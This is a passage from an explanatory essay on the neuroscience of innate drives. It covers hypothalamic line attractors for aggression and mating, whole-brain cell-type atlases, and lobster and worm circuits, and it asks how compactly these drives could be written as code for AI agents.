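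Work on the formula in 2025 and 2026 has relied more on simulation than on new animal experiments of this kind. Yoshida and colleagues review the theory and argue that it suits robots, which would have to move about to meet their needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) use such rewards in artificial agents. Simulations can show whether the equations produce sensible behaviour, but they can't show whether a rat's brain uses them.

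The equations also don't specify which needs an animal has. Slime Mold Time Mold note that sailors with scurvy apparently did not crave lemons or cabbage, although they were dying from a lack of vitamin C. Most mammals make their own vitamin C and don't need such a craving, and our ancestors usually got enough from their food. An engineer who derived a list of human drives from what the body requires would wrongly include a drive for vitamin C.

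Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards tied to a quantity the body regulates, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a challenge. One could try proposing more set points. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest one for doing a fair share of a group's work, and another for looking at animals. They accept that if the second exists, people kept away from the zoo should look at geese in the park instead, and people who have just spent a day at the zoo should be ready to go home. A set point for friendship would need to pass a similar test, perhaps by predicting when someone who has spent the weekend with friends will turn down another invitation.

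## Aggression and mating as lasting internal states

Aggression can protect food, territory or mates, but it has no obvious set point from which Keramati and Gutkin's formula could measure a deviation. Like hunger, it can outlast whatever triggered it. Since 2023, David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has argued that a mouse's lasting readiness to fight corresponds to a single, slowly changing number, which researchers can extract from recordings of about a hundred neurons. If the laboratory is right, this part of aggression can be described very compactly, even though the drive as a whole is complicated.

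### Neurons that start fights

The ventromedial hypothalamus sits just above the arcuate nucleus, which contains the AgRP neurons. Neurons in its lower outer part play a large role in fighting. According to *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*, activating them with light made mice attack males, castrated males, females and inanimate objects, while silencing them reduced attacks. As the stimulation gets stronger, a male goes from sniffing to mounting another male as a show of dominance, and then to attacking.

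Stimulating a different region, the medial preoptic area, promotes mating. *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating* reports that stimulated males start to sing, a sign of sexual arousal, but mount only if a suitable three-dimensional target is present. The drive seems to ready the mouse for a kind of act, and the target determines when it happens. *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus* presents evidence that the same ventromedial neurons can promote attack or avoidance, depending on context and earlier defeats. It also notes that some mice briefly backed away when researchers first stimulated these neurons.

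Few of these neurons fire mainly during attacks, which is surprising if they cause attacks. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed recordings of 306 ventromedial neurons from three male mice. Most responded to the presence of a male or of a female, whatever the recorded mouse was doing. By contrast, many neurons in the medial preoptic area responded to one particular act, such as mounting.

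### From a hundred neurons to one number

Nair and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in the whole population. Their model replaces the activity of all the recorded neurons with a short list of numbers, *x*, and updates the list at every frame of the recording:

*x*ₜ = *A x*ₜ₋₁ + *V u*ₜ + *b*

The inputs *u* are the distance between the two mice and the angle at which the resident faced the intruder. The table *A* determines how each number carries over to the next frame, *V* determines how strongly the inputs affect those numbers, and *b* is a constant. A second equation, *y*ₜ = *C x*ₜ + *d*, predicts each neuron's activity from the short list. The model also switches between several versions of *A*, *V* and *b*, because one version can't describe the whole encounter.

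When the state is a single number *x* and there is a single input *u*, the first equation becomes *x*ₜ = *a x*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ. Once the input stops, *x* is multiplied by *a* at every frame. At 15 frames a second, an *a* of 0.99 gives a time constant of about 7 seconds, and an *a* of 0.9993 gives about 95 seconds.

The fitting program searches for the values that make the recorded activity most probable, without using any record of when the mouse sniffed or attacked. Nair and colleagues then chose the smallest model that captured 90% of the variance. In each of six mice, this model had seven or eight numbers and three or four versions of the tables. One of the numbers had a time constant of over 100 seconds, much longer than the rest.

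A number that changes this slowly produces an approximate line attractor. While a marble in a bowl always rolls back to the same spot, a marble in a nearly level gutter stays roughly where someone puts it. If it is pushed up the side, it rolls back down to about the same place along the gutter. Similarly, when a second intruder arrived, the neurons' activity jumped away from the line and then returned to nearly the point it had left.

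When the researchers compared the slow number with video of the mice, it tracked the fight. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. Attacks lasted about five seconds each, but the number stayed high between them, and it took tens of seconds to decay after the intruder had gone. A simple threshold distinguished attack from sniffing well, and a threshold chosen for one mouse also worked for others. None of the other numbers could do this better than chance. A program based on these results might read:

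```
aggression = keep * aggression + provocation
if intruder_in_reach:
    if aggression > high: attack()
    elif aggression > medium: mount()
    else: sniff()
```

The fitted model is much longer than the short program. It has eight numbers, two inputs and four versions of the tables, so *A*, *V* and *b* contain 352 values in total, and each recorded neuron adds at least nine more. The short program leaves out most of the activity, since the slow number accounted for only about 20% of the variance. It also can't predict exactly when an attack will start, because the slow number was about the same during an attack as during sniffing in the second before it.

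Not every mouse followed the sequence from sniffing to attack either. Nair and colleagues left eight of their 14 mice out of that part of the analysis, because five attacked without sniffing or mounting first and three never attacked. Across all 14, mice with longer time constants spent more time attacking (*r*² = 0.77). This could mean that a more persistent state makes a mouse more aggressive. But continued fighting also keeps stimulating the mouse's neurons, and a model that lacks the right inputs could therefore overestimate the time constant.

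### Could the line be an artefact?

Nair and colleagues measured how line-like the activity was by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest time constant and the second longest. They treated a score above zero as a sign of a line attractor, but any two unequal time constants would give a positive score. Their comparison between regions is more informative, because scores in the medial preoptic area were close to zero. The recorded encounters between males were also short, averaging about five minutes, only three times as long as a 100-second time constant, so a lingering smell might look like a slow process inside the hypothalamus.

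Another problem is that microscopy records only some of the neurons in a circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* tested the effect of fitting models to part of an artificial network with known wiring. In some networks, activity lasts because each group of neurons passes it to the next, without any state that sustains itself. Linear models fitted to partial recordings from such networks wrongly showed line attractors.

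Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* that the fitting method usually gives no measure of confidence in the dynamics it finds, and that it can produce false oscillations where the model switches between tables. They developed a smoother method that estimates confidence, and applied it to 104 neurons from one of the original mice. The result still resembled a line attractor, which makes an artefact of the original method less likely. It can't replace an independent experiment, though, because the data were the same and the two teams shared several members.

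Even a correct model may be simple because the experiment was simple. In *Dimensionality*, an essay for the neuroscience site The Transmitter, Perich (2026) argues that we should probably expect low-dimensional activity from the limited tasks typical of laboratories. Researchers needed more dimensions to describe motor cortex activity during a wide range of movements than during simple reaching. A male mouse with one intruder in his cage has few things to do, and describing his brain activity might take more numbers if he also had to find food and watch for hawks.

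Perich also warns that "dimensionality" has several meanings. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional, but folding it into a crane makes a shape that takes three dimensions to describe. In rats, the activity of more than a hundred neurons that track location mostly fits in about six dimensions, but within those it lies on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. Similarly, the aggression line has one dimension but lies in a space of seven or eight. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't measure how long a description has to be, and it leaves out the rules for how activity moves along the line.

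An abstract on the seminar site World Wide distinguishes the claim that reducing dimensions helps people make sense of neural data from the stronger claim that it brings them closer to how circuits compute. The speaker adds that seemingly harmless choices in the analysis can make either claim seem true. The weaker claim may be enough for an engineer who wants an agent with a lasting mood.

### Stimulating five neurons

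The best test of a line attractor is to disturb the neural activity and see where it goes. Disturbing chosen neurons required a microscope that holds the mouse's head still, so the mouse couldn't fight. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues instead let mice watch other mice fight in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor during fighting also contributed when the mice watched a fight.

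The researchers fitted the model while a mouse watched other mice fight, then removed the fighters and picked five neurons that contributed strongly to the model's slow variable or to a faster one. They stimulated all five with two-second pulses of light, with 20 seconds between pulses.

| Neurons stimulated | What happened |
|---|---|
| Five "slow" neurons | Activity rose further with each pulse and decayed slowly, levelling off after the third |
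| Five "fast" neurons | Activity left the line during each pulse, then returned to about where it had been |
| Slow neurons, then fast ones | Activity returned to the higher position that the slow neurons had produced |
| Neurons that contributed to neither number | Neither number changed |

A population that merely followed a slow signal from the senses wouldn't behave this way, because there was no longer a fight to watch. Activity also spread between slow neurons. When the researchers stimulated these neurons one at a time, the stimulated neuron clearly affected the other in about 36% of the pairs tested. In mice where these effects were stronger, activity decayed more slowly while the mice watched fights (*r*² = 0.87, in eight mice). The strength of the connections didn't predict how quickly activity rose, which suggests that signals from elsewhere drive the rise.

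These results strongly support a lasting state in the ventromedial hypothalamus, although signals could still loop through other regions. They don't show that stimulating five neurons can make a mouse angry, because the mice didn't visibly change their behaviour during stimulation. The link to aggression depends on other experiments, including one in which reactivating neurons that respond to watching fights made mice attack. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) suggests a way to improve such tests. In simulations that included a line attractor, models recovered the true dynamics better when there were more interventions, with varied strengths and irregular timing. Vinograd and colleagues varied the strength of the light but spaced the pulses evenly within each test.

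### What keeps the activity going

Most models of line attractors rely on neurons that excite each other through fast synapses. In the simplest loop, the time constant is *τ*/(1 − *g*), where *τ* is how long the effect of one signal lasts and *g* is the fraction of the activity that the loop feeds back. If *τ* is 0.1 seconds, a time constant of 100 seconds requires a *g* of 0.999, and reducing *g* by just 1% cuts the time constant to 9 seconds. If *τ* is 20 seconds, *g* needs to be only 0.8, and the same 1% reduction leaves a time constant of 96 seconds. A loop with slow signals can therefore work with much less precise connection strengths.

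Vinograd and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating networks of spiking neurons. At the connection density they had measured, fast synapses couldn't reproduce the observed persistence, but signals lasting around 20 seconds could if the network also had fast inhibition. Neuropeptides are obvious candidates for such signals. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin in these neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states*, this prevented the line attractor from forming and made the mice less aggressive.

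*Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* reports that stimulating certain neurons for 30 seconds made female fruit flies aggressive for at least ten minutes, although those neurons didn't stay active. Hunger in mice also outlasts the firing of AgRP neurons. So the line `aggression = keep * aggression + provocation` could describe both flies and mice, even if the variable corresponds to continued firing in only one of them.

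### Mating needs more than one template

Nair and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to recordings from the medial preoptic area of three mating males, but found no variable that decayed especially slowly. Activity instead moved around a loop, at about 19° during sniffing, 80° during mounting and 132° during intromission, with different neurons active at each stage. Activity in the ventromedial hypothalamus did form a line during mating, but only about 8% of the neurons that contributed to it also contributed to the aggression line. Nair and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial hypothalamus represents how strongly the animal is motivated, while the preoptic area helps select the act. A programmer would need a slowly decaying variable for the ventromedial hypothalamus and a sequence of steps for the preoptic area.

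*Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* complicates this division. In female mice that attacked pups, activity in the medial preoptic area changed when the aggression began and stayed changed, tracking a prolonged aggressive state better than individual attacks. This may not be a line attractor, but it shows that the preoptic area can also hold a lasting state.

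*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from the ventromedial hypothalamus of 15 sexually receptive females. One number computed from this neural activity changed slowly, with an average time constant of 111 seconds, compared with 25 for the next slowest. It rose with contact from the male, peaked just before he ejaculated and then fell. To test whether it needed continued contact, the researchers used light to put the male into a defensive state, which stopped him mating for one to five minutes. The female's slow number still stayed high for minutes. In three freely moving females, the researchers also briefly inhibited the region and saw activity leave the line attractor and then return to it.

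The line attractor appeared and disappeared with the female's reproductive cycle. Among four females recorded on several days, the longest time constant was nearly four times the second longest on receptive days, but the two were almost equal on unreceptive days. Removing the ovaries abolished the line attractor, and hormone injections restored it. Males sometimes mounted unreceptive females, but activity along the line stayed low, so it didn't just reflect physical contact.

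Across 50 trials, the slow number explained 62% of the variation in how long females spent accepting the male's advances. The average activity of all the recorded neurons didn't correlate with this behaviour. Fibre recordings like those of the feeding mice could therefore miss the variable a programmer most needs.

### What sets the number

Hormones change how well the female's state persists, so `keep` can't be a constant. Ann Kennedy, a theoretical neuroscientist and co-author of the 2023 study, has argued for combining top-down theory, which starts with what an animal has to do, with bottom-up theory, which starts with cells and molecules. The slow number gives a top-down explanation of how a mouse can stay ready to fight between attacks, but explaining why the readiness lasts longer on some days requires bottom-up theory.

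In *Ann Kennedy explains the theoretical neuroscience of survival behaviors* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Kennedy said that loops of neurons can produce long timescales, but that most of them probably come from other sources, including molecular signals, hormones in the blood and changes in gene expression. She compared neuropeptides to a context signal that makes the same network behave differently. A model fitted to five minutes of activity can treat a hormone level as fixed, but a description of the drive has to include it.

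Hunger also affects aggression. *A line attractor maintains aggressiveness during feeding in “hangry” mice* found that moderate fasting made mice attack sooner and more often, while the slow number rose faster and the line became more stable. Prolonged starvation suppressed aggression and eliminated the line. Activating AgRP neurons by different amounts in well-fed mice reproduced both effects. The hunger variable must therefore act on the aggression program through a rule that increases aggression as hunger rises, then shuts it off when hunger becomes extreme. When both food and an intruder were present, hungry mice alternated between eating and fighting. During eating, activity moved off the line but the slow number didn't change, and afterwards the mice went back to fighting.

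Several other inputs also affect aggression. The neurons fire more when another male or male urine is nearby. Winning a series of fights strengthens connections in the region and makes a mouse more aggressive. In nursing mothers, a distinct group of ventromedial neurons drives attacks on intruders of both sexes. Researchers don't know which neurons respond to the slowly changing signal and trigger an attack. Anderson told The Transmitter, "There must be other neurons in the brain listening to the attractor."

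A fuller program would put the known influences into two functions:

```
keep        = persistence(hunger, hormones, peptides)
provocation = threat(smell, distance, sex, past_fights, nursing)
aggression  = keep * aggression + provocation
```

Only the third line has been tested directly, in the stimulation experiments. The first two are the sort of business logic Byrnes expects to find in the hypothalamus, but so far they list inputs without the rules for combining them. A programmer would still have to guess how a mouse that has missed a meal and lost its last fight will respond to a strange male.

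## Thousands of neuron types in the mouse brain atlases

The well-studied neurons behind hunger, thirst and aggression are a small sample of those in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes's estimate of a few thousand lines also depends on how many other groups of neurons there are and whether each does a different job. In 2023, several teams published atlases that sort the neurons of the whole mouse brain into about 5,000 types, most of them in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

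### How an atlas sorts neurons

Almost every cell in a mouse carries the same genes but uses only some of them. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, so its RNA shows which genes are active. For *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues dissected the brains of 317 mice, separated the cells and read the RNA in about 7 million of them. After discarding damaged cells and debris, they had about 4 million left. A program grouped cells with similar RNA into clusters, then split those wherever it found clear differences, producing 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them made up of neurons. The team also grouped the clusters more broadly into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes.

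Once the cells are separated, there is no way to tell where each one was in the brain. The team therefore cut another mouse's brain into thin slices and used fluorescent probes to detect 500 informative genes in cells still in place. They then compared these cells with the clusters to find where each type was. In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) did the same with over 1,100 genes in about 10 million cells from four mice, and located more than 99% of the clusters.

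*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev et al., 2023) used a different method on 4.4 million cell nuclei. Its program stopped splitting a cluster when the parts no longer differed in at least three clear marker genes. It found 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. The two totals are close, but both depend on the rule for when to stop splitting. A stricter rule would have produced fewer types from the same cells.

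A small combination of genes is enough to distinguish most types from all the others. Langlieb and colleagues found such a combination for 93% of their types, with a median of three genes. Yao and colleagues assigned cells to subclasses with 94% accuracy using just 534 genes, all of them for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. Different combinations of the same genes can therefore label thousands of types.

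### Where the types are

Yao and colleagues' clusters divide roughly as follows. The midbrain and hindbrain together contain the brainstem, and the extended amygdala lies next to the hypothalamus and has similar neurons.

| Neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
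| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its neighbour, the habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The rows add up to more than 5,205 because some types near the front of the hypothalamus appear in two rows. The cortex and related structures in the first row have 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major division, and the researchers sampled far more cells there, so they are unlikely to have missed many cortical types. They are more likely to have missed types in the brainstem, where large, fragile neurons often died when the researchers separated the cells. Hongkui Zeng, who worked on the atlas, said in The Scientist's *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain* that the team had assumed other regions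 would resemble the cortex.

Types in the hypothalamus and brainstem also tend to occupy small areas, but these areas overlap. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each cell and found more subclasses of neuron mixed together in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus than elsewhere. A programmer therefore couldn't write one rule for each visible area, which is the problem Byrnes had with his flashcards.

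The most detailed count of cell types in the human hypothalamus comes from Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*. They combined 433,369 cells from 11 donors, including 166,475 neurons, and sorted them at five levels of detail, with 4, 13, 52, 156 and 452 clusters. Of the 452 finest clusters, 413 were neurons. They compared these with 320 neuron types from *HypoMap*, a 2022 atlas of the mouse hypothalamus built from 384,925 cells.

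About a third of the human types, 131 of 413, had no match in the mouse, and 70 of the 320 mouse types had no match in humans. Some of the mismatch arose because the two atlases cover slightly different areas. But in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both sampled well, 30 of 91 human types still had no match.

Even neuron types that match between mice and humans can differ in ways that affect behaviour. In mice, separate populations of POMC neurons respond to leptin and to the gut hormone GLP-1, but in humans the main type of POMC neuron has receptors for both. Anyone who worked out a list of rules in mice would have to check it again in people, although a type with no match in the other species could still do a familiar job.

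### Copying and diversifying

Neuroscientists had expected to find the greatest variety of neurons in the cortex. In 2004, Richard Masland, who had helped classify the neurons of the retina, suggested that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 types. Chen and Macosko (2026), who both worked on Langlieb and colleagues' atlas, propose a reason why so much of the variety is elsewhere. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, they adopt Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems, and argue that learning regions grow by copying a few types of neuron many times, while steering regions grow by adding new types.

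They express this as a power law:

number of types = *c* × (number of neurons)^*α*

The exponent *α* is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. For example, using hypothetical values, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about three times as many types if *α* were 0.5 and about 16 times as many if it were 1.2.

The learning regions run general-purpose learning algorithms, so their cells don't need to specialise by subject. Much the same types of neuron can learn to recognise faces in one part of the cortex and language in another, because what they learn depends mostly on their inputs and training. Adding neurons gives such a region more capacity, just as adding weights to an artificial network can improve it without any change to the code. Chen and Macosko think this explains how our ancestors' cortex could double in size relative to that of chimpanzees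 in only 6 million years. Evolution only had to make the cells that produce cortical neurons divide more. Small differences between cortical areas would be adjustments to the algorithm's settings.

Chen and Macosko's steering regions also include the pallidum, a region close to the striatum. They use swallowing as an example of what steering regions do. A circuit in the lower brainstem has to contract dozens of muscles in the right order, track breathing to keep food out of the airway, and respond to what is in the mouth and stomach. Hundreds of other innate behaviours have their own inputs, outputs and timing. Extra copies of the swallowing neurons would provide a cleaner signal and some protection against injury, but they wouldn't help the animal vomit or sneeze. Evolution has to supply new circuitry for each new problem, and Chen and Macosko think it usually does so with new cell types.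 They cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling loneliness.

They conclude that researchers can't study one steering circuit and apply its principles to the rest, as they might in the cortex. The only way to understand these regions is by "exhaustively characterizing" the business logic in thousands of cell types.

Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the concept of the subsystems, long discussions and help with the writing, and they also thank Marblestone. Their paper is therefore not independent support for Byrnes's theory. The cell counts are better evidence because the atlas teams collected them without relying on his division of the brain.

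Chen and Macosko describe the neurons of the hypothalamus and brainstem as highly distinct. Yao and colleagues, who report similar counts, found that types there are more closely related to each other than types in the cortex or cerebellum are, with fewer genes separating them. Two neurons that differ in only a few genes can still have different functions, especially if one of those genes encodes a receptor. But smaller differences make it less safe to assume that each type needs its own rules.

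The two groups also disagree about evolution. Yao and colleagues suggest that neuron types in the lower part of the brain have changed little, because animals depend on them for survival, while those in the upper part have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko say that the learning regions have kept similar numbers of types as animals evolved, and that evolution continues to add new ones to the steering regions. A mouse atlas alone can't show which view is right, because it covers one species at one time.

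The comparison between mice and humans raises a problem for the power law. The human hypothalamus is a few hundred times larger than a mouse's and must have several times as many neurons, but Tadross and colleagues found only 1.3 times as many types. The law's exponent is above 1, so the number of types should have grown by a larger factor than the number of neurons. The human atlas sampled fewer neurons, so it may have missed some rare types. There is also little evidence from other primates, because *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The law may describe differences between regions of one brain better than growth from one species to another. If so, a short description of human drives might not need many more entries than a description of a mouse's.

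### Connections between the groups

Counting neuron types doesn't show how they affect each other. *Macroscale intrinsic network architecture of the hypothalamus* (Hahn et al., 2019), a survey of connections within the rat hypothalamus, is a start. Hahn, Larry Swanson and others compiled it from published experiments and new ones. They found 7,982 connections, 48% of those possible between the 65 regions on each side.

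The most connected regions also had the strongest association with inhibition. In USC Dornsife's *Neurobiologists help untangle the brain's life-support network*, Hahn said that the hypothalamus might be restrained but primed for action, like water behind a dam, though he added that nobody knows what this does in practice. Some regions also have many connections to the rest of the brain. *Connections of the juxtaventromedial region of the lateral hypothalamic area* describes several hundred for one small part of the hypothalamus, and warns against predicting that part's function because it has so many.

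A connection between two regions may involve very few of their cells. Burdakov and Karnani (2020), in *Ultra-sparse Connectivity within the Lateral Hypothalamus*, tested for synapses between individual neurons and found them extremely rare. But neurons can also affect each other without synapses, through neuropeptides. Langlieb and colleagues found that 81% of cell types in the mouse brain make at least one neuropeptide, and that 92% have receptors for more than three. So the 2019 survey may exaggerate how much some regions interact, and it leaves out other interactions.

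### From types to lines of code

The following figures are a rough calculation made for this comparison, because the atlas papers don't convert neuron types into lines of code. The program for AgRP neurons came to a little over 20 lines. If every group of neurons needed 20 lines, 300 groups would take 6,000 lines and 3,000 groups would take 60,000. At 50 lines to a page, that is 120 pages for 300 groups and 1,200 pages for 3,000.

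The right number of groups depends on the region and on how finely the researchers divide it:

| What is counted | Groups | Lines at 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse hypothalamus, in *HypoMap* | 320 | 6,400 |
| Human hypothalamus, in Tadross and colleagues | 413 | 8,260 |
| Mouse hypothalamus and extended amygdala, in Yao and colleagues | 1,404 | 28,080 |
| The same, plus the midbrain, hindbrain and inhibitory neurons of the cerebellum | 3,875 | 77,500 |

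Byrnes's estimate was for the human hypothalamus alone, so the second row is the fairest comparison. Its figure is at most a few times larger than his, which is close for a guess he made with low confidence. Even the figure in the last row is far below a million lines, and the size of the genome doesn't rule it out.

These totals could easily be too high, because one set of rules may cover several types. AgRP neurons form one type in the human atlas, but *HypoMap* splits them into five. Tadross and colleagues caution that this may only be because the mouse atlas had 5,244 of these neurons and the human one had 373. The 20-line program covers all five mouse types, since the experiments behind it treated AgRP neurons as a single group. If other groups split in the same way, the 320 types in the mouse hypothalamus would make only 64 groups, and their rules would fit in about 1,300 lines.

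Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters may not be real types. When they tested their sorting on cells they had held back, it recovered the original cluster about 87% of the time, compared with 98% for the broader subclasses. Langlieb and colleagues add that some clusters may be temporary states that change with an animal's experiences. A program could represent such a state by changing a variable in an existing rule.

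Real types can also differ in gene activity without differing in what they do. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) presents a mouse atlas that combines gene activity with the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons, which existing atlases didn't do. It may help researchers decide which types to merge. But shape and electrical behaviour don't show what a neuron is for. To find that out, researchers will usually have to switch the neurons on or off and watch the animal.

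An AI designer could also leave out much of the list. About 2,500 of the types in the last row are in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and many of them probably serve breathing, swallowing, posture and other functions that a software agent doesn't have. The designer couldn't skip the whole brainstem, because it also contains dopamine neurons and some of the detectors an animal uses to identify what it is facing.

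On the other hand, the totals could be too low because they leave out most interactions between groups. The AgRP program includes the effects of hunger on pain and body heat, but not its effect on aggression. With 300 groups, there are 44,850 pairs that might each need a line describing how they interact. If one pair in a hundred does, the total grows by about 450 lines, and if one in ten does, by about 4,500. With 3,000 groups, there are about 4.5 million pairs, and the same proportions would add 45,000 or 450,000 lines. Interactions could therefore make a description of 3,000 groups unmanageable, while a description of 300 would only become somewhat longer.

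The wiring survey suggests a smaller number for the hypothalamus. If the two sides mirror each other, its 7,982 connections amount to about 4,000 different ones, so giving each its own line would add only about 4,000 lines. This would leave out peptides that drift between regions without a direct connection, and rules that depend on three or more groups at once. Researchers can narrow down the pairs worth testing by using the atlases to see which types release a peptide and which have a receptor for it. But they would not have learned from an atlas that mice fight more when hungry and stop fighting when starving.

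## Small circuits that resist full explanation

An atlas of cell types leaves out most of what the cells do to each other, and even a complete wiring diagram may not make the rules obvious. Biologists have studied the thirty neurons that run a lobster's stomach for decades and have identified every one, but they still can't fully explain how the cluster works. They have also identified every neuron in a millimetre-long worm, and can't fully explain its nervous system either. The hypothalamus has millions of neurons, so trying to describe it in a few thousand lines may seem naive.

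Byrnes accepts most of this evidence but not the conclusion. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that a circuit can have a useful function that a person can describe briefly, even if nobody ever works out how the circuit performs it. How well this supports his estimate depends on how much the brief description can predict.

### Thirty neurons in a lobster's stomach

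In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the muscles that grind and filter food. Its best-studied output is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons, PD, LP and PY, fire in a sequence that repeats about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker neuron and the PD neurons fire together and inhibit the other two groups, which then fire as they recover from the inhibition. In 1980, the neuroscientist Allen Selverston asked in the title of a paper whether rhythm circuits like this one were understandable.

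Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has shown why small circuits are so hard to explain. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. They also used five versions of the pacemaker neuron, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron. They simulated every combination, a total of 5⁶ × 6⁴, or 20,250,000, circuits, and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

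| Requirement | Circuits that met it |
|---|---|
| The three neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 (20%) |
| All 15 measures of timing are within the lobsters' range | 452,516 (2.2%) |
| All 15 measures are within 10% of one chosen circuit's | 207, 633 or 534, for a slow, medium or fast circuit |

The 452,516 circuits in the second row included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Most synapses varied over the full range even among the closely matched circuits in the last row.

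The settings matter, since about 98% of the circuits failed the lobster test. But the rhythm depends on the balance among them, so knowing the strength of one synapse is of little use without knowing the others. The evidence for degeneracy is stronger here than in the hunger network model, because the test was stricter and real animals vary too. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the important quantities differ two- to sixfold between individuals. She concludes that each animal, at any moment in its life, has found its own way of producing a "good enough" rhythm. An explanation of how the parts produce the rhythm in one crab may therefore not hold for another.

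Byrnes's answer is that the circuit's function is only a rhythm, and he writes, "I can do that in one line of Python." Describing the average lobster takes four:

```
phase = (time / 1.5 seconds) mod 1
PD fires from phase 0.00 to 0.39
LP fires from phase 0.53 to 0.80
PY fires from phase 0.76 to 1.11
```

The numbers are averages from the 99 recordings. PY's burst runs over into the next cycle. These lines would predict a healthy lobster's rhythm fairly well, even though they don't mention any synapses. The search also produced some short explanations of the mechanism. For example, fast, medium and slow circuits used different pacemakers but the same versions of LP and PY, so the pacemaker largely sets the speed.

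The four lines fail under extreme conditions. The crab's rhythm survives large changes in temperature and acidity but breaks down at extreme temperatures, and *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances* describes how the breakdown differs between animals. Adding a line about heat wouldn't fix this, because predicting the breakdown requires knowing the individual crab's settings. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports simulations of 100 degenerate circuits in which the rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties, which suggests examining those electrical properties first.

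Neuropeptides cause a milder problem. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes a peptide that makes a neuron normally active only in the pyloric rhythm also join a slower chewing rhythm. A programmer could add that rule in a line or two. Peptides may even make a general description easier to write. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, moderate doses of two or more modulators together made the rhythms of different animals more alike. Experiments on isolated ganglia, which lack their usual supply of these chemicals, may therefore overstate how much intact animals differ.

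An engineer who needs a rhythm can ignore all of this. For a drive such as parental care, the equivalent of extreme heat would be a situation the species never met while evolving. A short description that fits normal behaviour might not cover that situation, and an agent built from it would do whatever its code implied, which might not be what the animal would do.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

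The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of their connections, or connectome, in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that this map left a major gap in the nerve cord, but the worm became the standard example of a nervous system with a known connectome.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, tested how well the map predicts the flow of signals. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, then stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others in the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

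The researchers compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring. Pairs with a direct connection were more likely to pass a signal, and pairs predicted to respond strongly tended to do so. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response. The simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is equivalent to guessing the average response for every pair. It still matched poorly when the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their data.

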